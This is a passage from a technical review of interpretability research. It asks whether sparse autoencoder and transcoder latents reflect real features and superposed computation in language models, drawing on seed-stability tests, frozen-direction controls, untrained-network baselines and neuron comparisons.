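A nested dictionary will produce general latents whether or not the network has general features. For example, a network might have three features that never occur together and whose directions have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.2 because the space is crowded. A prefix with room for one latent could point it at one of the features or at their average. If the features are equally common and have length one, pointing it at one feature recovers 36% of the total squared length, while pointing it at the average recovers 47%. The prefix will therefore learn a latent for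 "any of the three", although the network has no such variable. This latent could easily look meaningful if the three features were, say, names.

The kind of intervention Chanin and colleagues used for "short" could help distinguish such a latent from a real parent feature. Without it, needing fewer latents may mean only that the nested dictionary has replaced several real features with an average that is good enough for the chosen task.

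Nesting also doesn't stop a dictionary from tiling manifolds, though it might discourage very fine tiling. If four latents in the first prefix reconstruct a circle, later latents have little to add. But a larger first prefix can tile the circle by itself, and Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B on average across five SAE types, including a Matryoshka SAE. Latents that tile a manifold could therefore appear in similar numbers in both the flat and the nested dictionary, and comparing the two would then lead us to wrongly count these latents as separate functions of the network.

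## Controls with new seeds, frozen directions and untrained networks

Comparing flat and nested dictionaries means changing the training objective. Researchers can also keep the objective and retrain the dictionary from a new random seed, freeze part of it during training, or train it on an untrained network. A latent that reflects the network should reappear when the seed changes. A score that measures how well a dictionary has found a network's learned features should fall when the dictionary's directions are random or the network is untrained.

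### Retraining with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in the small language model Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their random initial weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

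These figures seem to conflict with the 94% match that Leask and colleagues found between two GPT-2 SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found an intermediate rate. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average.

| Model | Width | What has to match | Average share matched in another run |
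|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | Decoder direction | 94% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder direction | 75% |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder weights and decoder direction | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Encoder weights and decoder direction | 30% |

Width explains part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that wider Pythia SAEs overlapped less. The type of SAE also matters, because the 94% comes from ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and the 75% from TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two types on the same GPT-2 layer, at the same width and nearly the same L0. In the ReLU SAE, 81% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, compared with 52% in the TopK SAE, though the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

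The results also depend on the matching rule. Both studies got nearly the same matches whether they paired latents one to one or gave each latent its most similar counterpart. A rule is stricter if it also requires the encoder weights to match, or if it requires a latent to return in nearly every run instead of in one other run. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. By that standard, 45% to 52% of latents in their main setting are stable and 8% to 10% are unstable, though the figures differ slightly between parts of the paper.

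Even when only stable latents are counted, the number depends on the dictionary's width. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened the dictionary at the same GPT-2 layer from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share hardly changed, from 44.7% to 43.2%, so the number of stable latents rose from about 7,300 to about 28,300. In other layers and models the stable share rose or fell with width, but in most of them the number of stable latents still grew a lot.

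Keeping only the latents shared between seeds would still leave more latents than neurons in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. If only 30% of its 3,636 latents were shared, about 1,090 would remain, roughly two for each of the 512 neurons. The 30% figure comes from a much wider dictionary on a different model, and a narrow ReLU SAE would probably have a larger share of latents in common between seeds.

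### What the unstable latents are

Unstable latents contribute little to the description of an activation. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents activate on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable and 38 are stable. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each kind, using four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

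Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A language model described the latents, and among those with good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words starting with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to the phrase "so as to".

Latents that are unstable across seeds can still reflect real features. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general directions and 20 features that all lie in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because different runs divided the plane differently. A researcher who discarded the unstable latents would have undercounted the real features. Bhalla and colleagues make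 a similar point about manifolds, which a dictionary can tile in many equally good ways.

There is some evidence that this happens in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in another, even though few individual latents matched. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs learn the same subspace with different bases. But this subspace is large. By their measure, the unstable latents fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable ones. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector. SAEs trained on the same activations should also tend to represent the directions in which those activations vary most. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence for a specific shared structure than it first appears.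 Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that their mechanism explains every unstable latent.

Paulo and Belrose raise another possibility, that each run misses some features. Many of the latents that appear in only one SAE are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. Across nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight, or roughly 103,000 in total. If these are all real features, a single dictionary gives far too low a count, but if they are different bases for the same subspaces, pooling seeds inflates the count just as extra width can.

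### Artifacts that return every time

Retraining detects an artifact only if many different dictionaries satisfy the training objective equally well. This is true of the two-cluster example of Makelov and colleagues, where 1,000 random latents described a single binary variable in 100 dimensions. In a second random set of 1,000, the closest match to a typical latent would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.35, so the 0.7 threshold would correctly reject nearly all of the latents.

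Other artifacts should pass the control with new seeds. In the example with 10 colours and 10 shapes, the 100 pair latents have a lower loss than the 20 single-feature latents whatever the seed, so successful training runs should keep finding the same 100. Absorption should also recur when full absorption minimises the sparsity penalty. This may be why the latents that split position in GPT-2 recurred across seeds more often than expected by chance. Stability across seeds is good evidence that a latent doesn't depend on the initial weights, but that stability can come from the network, the text or the objective.

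Latents in two SAEs can match because the SAEs started from the same initial weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers.

### Freezing the directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also tested how much a dictionary depends on its starting point. They noticed that after 5% of training, an SAE already explained 80% of the variance, close to its final 86%, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. So they trained SAEs with restrictions on what they could learn. One kind had decoder directions frozen at random values, and another had frozen encoder weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move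 but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The main experiments used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Classification with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
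| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would give a classification accuracy of 0.50. The editing test transfers the values of some latents from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

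In automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which passages activate it. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the paper reports the soft-frozen SAE's score as 0.87 in its abstract and 0.88 in its results. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that none of these scores can be used to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

Their word for these results, "match", is a little too strong. Over all the models, layers and SAE types they tested, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better at classification in 21 and at editing in 20. The soft-frozen SAE can also still change its directions substantially. Its similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular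 to its starting direction. This can't fully explain its performance, though, because tightening the limit to 0.95 (18 degrees) lowered classification only to 0.64 and editing only to 0.68.

The soft-frozen SAE's fully trainable encoder better explains the interpretability result. The score depends on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines, so the SAE could learn to respond to a coherent set of passages and still write an almost arbitrary vector. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

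Soft-frozen SAEs still pose a serious problem for counting features. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so if two soft-frozen SAEs had different seeds, a latent in one would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with the nearest starting direction in the other. Even if the latent that started there turned the full 37 degrees towards it, the similarity would reach only about 0.67. The two SAEs would therefore share almost no latents by the 0.7 rule, yet each would presumably score about 0.88 for interpretability. Together they would have 147,456 latents that look distinct and are easy to describe, and a third seed would add 73,728 more. The number of interpretable latents in this case grows with the number of latents trained, so we can't use it to work out how many features the model has.

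Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

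### A test that frozen directions fail

A dictionary with a frozen decoder does markedly worse than a trained one on at least one test, sparse control in the indirect-object task. Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing just a few latents could switch an attribute of the sentence, such as the repeated name. They judged success by whether the model then made the same prediction as when they made the correct edit directly.

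The limit on the number of latents probably explains the difference. Tens of thousands of random directions can approximate almost any edit if enough of them contribute, whereas an edit with a few latents needs directions close to the ones the model uses. The editing test of Korznikov and colleagues learns which latents to transfer, so it can spread a change over many of them. The two results do not directly conflict, because a completely frozen decoder also did worse on their test (0.56 against 0.72), and only the soft-frozen version did about as well as the trained SAE.

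Sparse control is the more relevant test for a claim about the number of functions, because it connects individual latents to variables the model uses. But it needs a task whose variables the researcher already knows, and if several latents split one variable, each could pass the test on its own share of the sentences.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another control lets the dictionary learn but removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the latents could still receive plausible automatic explanations. The paper's current title is more careful than an earlier one, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, because it places the problem in the metrics.

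Latents from an untrained transformer can get high interpretability scores because the network still receives real text and gives each token its own random vector. A latent that activates on the word "the" would get an excellent score, and its description would be correct, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned to compute. We therefore can't tell from a high interpretability score alone whether a latent reflects structure in the network or in its input.

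Seed stability distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than automatic description scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, using the same architecture and settings as for the trained one. A large share of latents was stable across seeds for the trained GPT-2, but that share collapsed for the random one, where unstable latents dominated over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the random network's latents could still score highly. This is strong evidence that the stable latents in that setting depend on something GPT-2 learned, and not only on the SAE objective and the text. The comparison covers only one small model and TopK SAEs, which are less stable than ReLU SAEs. A ReLU SAE might well find stable latents in an untrained network too, which would make stability less informative.

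The stable latents could still be artifacts despite this collapse. Training gives GPT-2 correlated, hierarchical features, and a dictionary can absorb or compose features in the same way every time only when they have that structure. A stable "red triangle" latent could be absent from the untrained network simply because that network has no "red" and "triangle" directions for the dictionary to combine.

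An untrained network is also an imperfect baseline for computation in superposition, because Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide random ReLU layer already contains approximate ANDs of its inputs. If a dictionary found stable conjunctions in an untrained MLP, only the excess in the trained MLP could be attributed to training. Gerasimov and colleagues worked with the residual stream, so their experiment doesn't provide this baseline, and Korznikov and colleagues did not run their frozen controls on transcoders.

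## How many transcoder latents correspond to something the MLP does

Transcoders allow a more direct check than retraining or freezing a dictionary. Latents and the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates both have input and output weights, so researchers can compare individual latents with individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) does this for 13 public transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A minority of the latents are close copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies often account for most of the activity. The other latents make up nearly all of the surplus of latents over neurons, and the evidence connecting them to the MLP's computation is much weaker.

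### Gated neurons

The neurons in these models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons described so far. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the input, g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x, and outputs

a = σ(g) · u

where σ is a smoothed version of the ReLU. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so a is roughly the product gu. It is then positive or negative depending on the sign of u. The MLP adds a times the neuron's output vector to its own output, so the two signs push the output in opposite directions.

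A neuron's positive and negative outputs also respond to different inputs. The gradient of gu with respect to x is u·w_gate + g·w_up. If g and u have similar sizes, this points roughly along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its output. Most of their experiments use layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 sign-split neurons.

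A gated neuron can detect two different things on its own, so a dictionary with two latents per neuron may simply have one for each sign of the neuron's output. This explanation doesn't apply to the seven latents per neuron in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which came from ReLU neurons, whose output is never negative.

### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder weights and decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same sign-split neuron. Such matches would not occur by chance, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, the nearest of 20,480 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.08.

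For latents with an encoder similarity of at least 0.7, the neuron's activation also predicts whether the latent fires, with a median AUC of about 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a typical neuron feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron, so it covers only part of what the neuron does.

The table shows how common neuron features are two thirds of the way through several models, at a threshold of 0.6.

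| Model | Transcoder width | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other latents on average, so they can be a small part of the dictionary and still dominate its activity. Part of the rise across the Gemma models occurs because larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoder stays the same width.

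The claim that neuron features make up over half of late-layer activity holds for only seven of the 13 transcoders, using a threshold of 0.7 and averaging over the second half of each model. The lowest share is 14%. The share also depends on how the transcoder was trained. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it is 64% in the public transcoder in the table but only 13% to 25% in the main series of TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves, though they used the stricter threshold for those.

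### Agreement with the MLP's slopes

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs without responding to the same input variables. Suppose two variables, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the training text, and an MLP neuron responds only to x₁. A latent that responds only to x₂ would give the right output on every token of that text. Changing x₁ alone would reveal the difference, because it would change the neuron's activation but not the latent's.

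The Jacobian captures this difference. It is a matrix that lists how much each output coordinate changes for a small change in each input coordinate. For a transcoder, it is the sum of one simple matrix per active latent, the product of the latent's decoder direction and its encoder weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared this sum with the MLP's own Jacobian by cosine similarity. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

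| Latents included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All active latents | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other latents | about 0.05 |

The same pattern appeared in six public Gemma transcoders, except in the last few layers, where the other latents did somewhat better for unknown reasons.

No transcoder with a few dozen active latents could match a matrix that reflects thousands of neurons, so a similarity of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds. But keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder has active latents, gives a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers.

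The neuron features score well partly by definition, since a latent with the same weights as a neuron will contribute nearly the same matrix. The low score of the other latents is more informative. If the MLP computed a function across many neurons, the slopes of those neurons would add up, and a latent for that function should improve the match. As a group, the other latents barely improve it. But a group score could hide a few thousand accurate latents among many inaccurate ones. A latent that fires on the right tokens for the wrong reasons, like the one that responds to x₂, would also fail the test, even though it would still be evidence that the MLP computes something on those tokens.

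### Recurrence at five widths

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 from different random seeds. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder similarities to it were both above 0.7, the rule Paulo and Belrose applied to SAEs. The last two columns of the table are calculated by subtracting the recurring neuron features from all recurring latents.

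| Width | Recurring latents | Recurring neuron features | Other recurring latents | Share of activations from these others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 | 6.3% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 | 6.4% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 | 6.3% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 | 4.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 | 3.2% |

At a width of one million, about 895,000 latents are live, or 87 per neuron. Only 22,000 recur (2.1 per neuron), almost the same as the number of sign-split neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening transcoders does not add many new stable latents. This is right for the total, since going from 256,000 latents to a million adds only 1,600 recurring ones.

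But within this total, the number of recurring neuron features levels off and then falls as the transcoder gets wider, while the number of other recurring latents keeps rising and is five times as high at the largest width as at the smallest. At a million latents, these other latents outnumber the recurring neuron features. They are rarely active, however. Of the 64 latents active on each token, about four were from this group in the narrowest transcoder and about two in the widest.

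The near-match between the 22,000 latents and the 20,480 sign-split neurons is something of a coincidence. Fewer than half of those latents match a neuron, so the transcoder has not found one for each sign-split neuron.

### Latents that stay where they started

Shabalin and Piotrowski's third test measures how far training moves each latent from its random starting weights. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder weights of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their starting directions. Other latents had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions, and many stayed above 0.8. The higher firing rate of neuron features does not fully explain why they moved further.

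This suggests that the extra latents are a different kind of artifact from the splitting and absorption described in earlier sections. They are random directions that training adjusted only enough to reduce the reconstruction error, much like the soft-frozen directions of Korznikov and colleagues.

The result also weakens the seed test. Shabalin and Piotrowski present the three tests as independent, but a latent that stays near its random starting point will almost certainly be different in another run. Low recurrence could therefore mean either that the MLP contains nothing more to find or that training stopped before the latents found it.

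Their second training procedure helps to separate these possibilities. It uses a different codebase, and its encoder weights normally start much smaller in wide dictionaries. These are the results for 262,000 latents on the same layer, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Procedure and type | Live latents | Neuron features | Recurring latents | Recurring share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
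| Main procedure, TopK | 259,000 | 14,000 | 21,000 | 8% |
| Second procedure, TopK | 83,000 | 14,000 | 28,000 | 34% |
| Second procedure, JumpReLU | 202,000 | 13,000 | 67,000 | 33% |

The number of neuron features hardly changes, which is good evidence that they reflect the MLP. The number of other recurring latents ranges from about 7,000 to at least 54,000. The JumpReLU transcoder has 6.5 recurring latents per neuron, or more than three per sign-split neuron, so the comparison with 20,480 depends on how the transcoder was trained.

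In a JumpReLU transcoder that started with the main procedure's larger weights, most live latents moved far from their starting point, including those that match no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have not explained the large recurring group in the JumpReLU transcoders.

Initialization also affects how many latents resemble neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder weights along neuron directions, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training converged faster to about the same loss. Very different sets of latents can evidently reach similar losses, so reconstruction quality gives little reason to prefer one set over another.

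### The recurring latents that match no neuron

The latents that reappear in a second run and whose function no single neuron performs are the experiment's strongest candidates for superposed computation. If all 11,500 of them at the largest width corresponded to separate functions, the layer would compute about one such function per neuron in addition to what the neurons do individually. That would be real superposition, but far less than if each of the 87 live latents per neuron were a separate function. The JumpReLU figure would give more than five such functions per neuron.

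Some of the "other" latents are probably neuron features that miss the threshold. A latent with similarities of 0.69 to a neuron goes into this group, and Shabalin and Piotrowski note that such near-matches are more common in TopK transcoders. Between 256,000 and one million latents, the number of recurring neuron features fell by 2,100 while the number of others rose by 3,700. If wider dictionaries make neuron features more specialised, and so less similar to their neurons, this could account for over half of the rise.

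Training could also create the other latents in the same way each time, because composed latents can lower the loss whatever the seed. The large difference between the two training procedures fits this explanation, but it also fits the possibility that the second procedure is better at finding real functions.

Counting only recurring latents could also make the total too low, because a function the MLP does compute may have no matching latent. Training on outputs doesn't reliably recover even functions known to be there. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second gated MLP, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the one at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. The student had the same design and width, so it could have copied every neuron, but it copied only 72.6% of them at a threshold of 0.7. A student half as wide copied 28.2%. For some of the missing neurons, several student neurons together approximated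 the output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the Jacobian similarity for all latents that match no neuron, most of which don't recur. Repeating the calculation for only those that recur would be a much better test. If the recurring latents matched the MLP's slopes much better than the rest, a shared bias of training would be a less likely explanation. Removing each one's contribution from the MLP's actual output would then show whether later layers use it.

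### Splitting by another route

Shabalin and Piotrowski write that splitting and absorption do not appear by default in the transcoders they trained. In a public transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they similarly found that a matched neuron usually has two neuron features, one per sign, with only an occasional extra copy.

This is less reassuring for other models. In the Gemma 3 27B transcoder, about 97,000 latents count as neuron features, but the layer has only 43,008 sign-split neurons, so each sign-split neuron must have more than two copies on average. Counting copies of neurons also cannot detect splitting among latents that match no neuron.

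Those latents may be connected to neurons more loosely. For each latent in the public 4B transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the neuron with the most similar weights. When the latent fired, that neuron was among the 128 most active in the layer 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. This would make sense if many latents fired on particular subsets of one neuron's activations.

They also built a transcoder that works this way by design. It has 327,680 latents, 16 for each sign-split neuron, and each latent can fire only when its neuron is among the most active. This transcoder left 22.1% of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary transcoder with the same number of active latents. Dividing neurons into pieces can therefore produce a very large dictionary that reconstructs the MLP's output nearly as well as an ordinary transcoder does.

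Latents that each cover only part of a neuron's activations may still be meaningful. Neurons were as easy to interpret as latents when a language model saw only the strongest activations of each, but harder when it saw examples from the whole range. When Shabalin and Piotrowski divided a neuron's activations into clusters, the language model could usually tell the clusters apart. If the network treats "red" and "transparent" as separate concepts although one neuron responds to both, two latents describe that neuron better than one. Counting the latents doesn't show which of these divisions the network itself makes.

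### Addition and position in a line

Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a transcoder's 131,072 latents for those that write into the same 16-dimensional subspace as these neurons. They found 87, of which 63 have decoder directions close to a neuron's and 24 match less well. They then subtracted the latents' contributions from the MLP's output and measured the model's accuracy at addition.

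| Contributions removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 well-matched latents | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | no noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 latents are artifacts of incomplete training. But removing the other 63 lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, while removing all 87 lowers it by 64, so the 24 matter a great deal once the others are gone. Only ten of the 24 activate on addition prompts. They may carry a redundant part of the signal, enough for the model to keep adding correctly in many cases. If so, they would describe individual neurons poorly but still describe something the MLP writes.

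For the count, 28 neurons have become 87 latents. Having one latent per sign could explain 56 of them.

The other case is the latents that track position in a line of text, which earlier looked like a dictionary dividing one smooth curve into arbitrary ranges. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the eight latents with the clearest peaks at particular positions. Seven of them each follow a single neuron that peaks at about the same place. At least in this MLP, then, the model's own neurons already divide the line into ranges, and most of these latents copy that division. In a broader sample of 142 latents across all layers that passed a looser filter for peaks, only 27 were neuron features. Some neurons also had two latents with slightly shifted peaks, as one would expect if the dictionary added further divisions.

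### Bigrams and the colour red

Transcoders reconstruct an MLP's output more accurately than an equal number of its most active neurons, and they have latents for some specific concepts that no neuron represents separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for such latents using 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they chose the single latent or neuron in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases when they used latents and for none when they used neurons.

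Detecting "social security" requires a conjunction of two words, so phrases like this are natural candidates for superposed computation. Classifiers using eight neurons detected the phrases with average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 in each layer, so the MLP's activations contain the information. But a random layer can also make conjunctions readable, and the transcoder's own ReLU could form the final detector.

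The number of phrase latents also depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder had a matching latent for 21.7% of the phrases, while an ordinary TopK transcoder had one for 2.6%, although the two detected the phrases about equally well. This makes it hard to tell how many phrases the MLP itself detects.

When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders has latents that respond only to "red". One such latent's decoder direction has a similarity of 0.73 to its nearest neuron and 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons.

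This could be a small example of computation in superposition, in which several neurons with mixed meanings together produce a cleaner signal. Ablations suggest that two of the three neurons help the model predict "red". However, a public transcoder for the same layer used only neuron features on the same prompt, including one that responds to both "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the example as preliminary and are uncertain whether the model represents the separate "red" that the first transcoder found.

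### Circuits made of neurons

If individual neurons have identifiable functions, a small number of them should be enough to explain a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are", kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's behaviour almost completely, and removing only those neurons almost eliminated it. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller for the same accuracy.

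Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from the output coordinates needed about 100 times as many units. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons are natural units of computation, unlike output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 whose automatic descriptions made sense, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For most groups, changing the neurons' activity altered the answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

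These results are strong evidence against treating single neurons as meaningless, but a small circuit does not rule out shared computation. In the earlier universal-AND example, each AND used about 100 of 10,000 neurons, so its circuit would also look sparse. Each neuron helped to compute thousands of ANDs, but this sharing would be visible only in the overlap between circuits. Testing for shared computation would require tracing many unrelated behaviours and checking how often the same neurons recur.

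*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with dictionaries on standard benchmarks. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the automated interpretability score was 0.79 for a transcoder, 0.78 for an SAE, and 0.77 for neurons, counting only the ten most active neurons per token. Neurons also showed almost no first-letter absorption. However, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAE latents perform much better than neurons, even counting only the most active neurons. The choice of examples may explain some of the disagreement, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons do well on their strongest activations and worse over their full range.

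Ye and colleagues also compared the transcoder's decoder directions with the neurons' output vectors. Of 16,384 latents, 527 (3.2%) had a similarity above 0.9 to some neuron, and 10,835 (66%) had no similarity above 0.3 to any neuron. They suggest that the transcoder may divide neurons into simpler parts or learn features the MLP doesn't have. The 66% may be too high, because their formula uses the largest positive similarity. A latent that reproduces a gated neuron's negative activations points opposite to that neuron's output vector, so it could count as unmatched.

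### Computation in the wrong layer

Comparing latents with neurons in one layer assumes that the transcoder attributes each function to the layer that computes it. This assumption is less safe for cross-layer transcoders, because their latents read the input of one MLP but can write to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on a small Boolean network with a known multi-step circuit. The transcoders reproduced the network's outputs but replaced the steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts. An earlier forum version found that common sparsity penalties can favour this replacement. A latent that writes the final answer directly can make a second latent in the later layer unnecessary, which lowers the penalty. The forum version also reports preliminary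 evidence from language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Testing a transcoder on unfamiliar inputs would catch some of these failures, but Lange argued in reply to comments on the post that this would not be enough. Two programs can give the same correct product for every pair of numbers even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

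Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble any neuron in the layer it reads from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They studied only two narrow transcoders and did not test whether the latents that write mainly to later layers misrepresent the model's computation. If such latents take shortcuts, each one is counted toward the layer it reads from, even when neurons in a later layer do the computation.

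## Evidence for superposed computation that does not rest on counting latents

Some evidence about computation in superposition doesn't depend on dictionaries. In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the target functions, so nobody has to estimate how many there are. The functions a language model computes aren't known in advance, but researchers can look for side effects that superposed computation should have on the model's activations and weights.

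### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

The best-known toy model comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a 2025 paper by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues about splitting up a network's weights. The network has 50 ReLU neurons and receives 100 inputs, most of which are zero. For each input x, it should output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection, which copies a layer's input to its output, supplies the x, so the neurons only need to compute ReLU(x). The naive solution gives one neuron to each of 50 inputs and none to the other 50. The trained network had lower error than this solution when inputs were sparse, so it appeared to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

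Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The model maps its 100 inputs into 1,000 dimensions along random directions and reads the outputs back along the same directions. These directions are not quite perpendicular, so each output picks up a little of every other input, typically about 3%. The neurons therefore have to cancel this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training the neurons alone on the labels

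y = ReLU(x) + Mx

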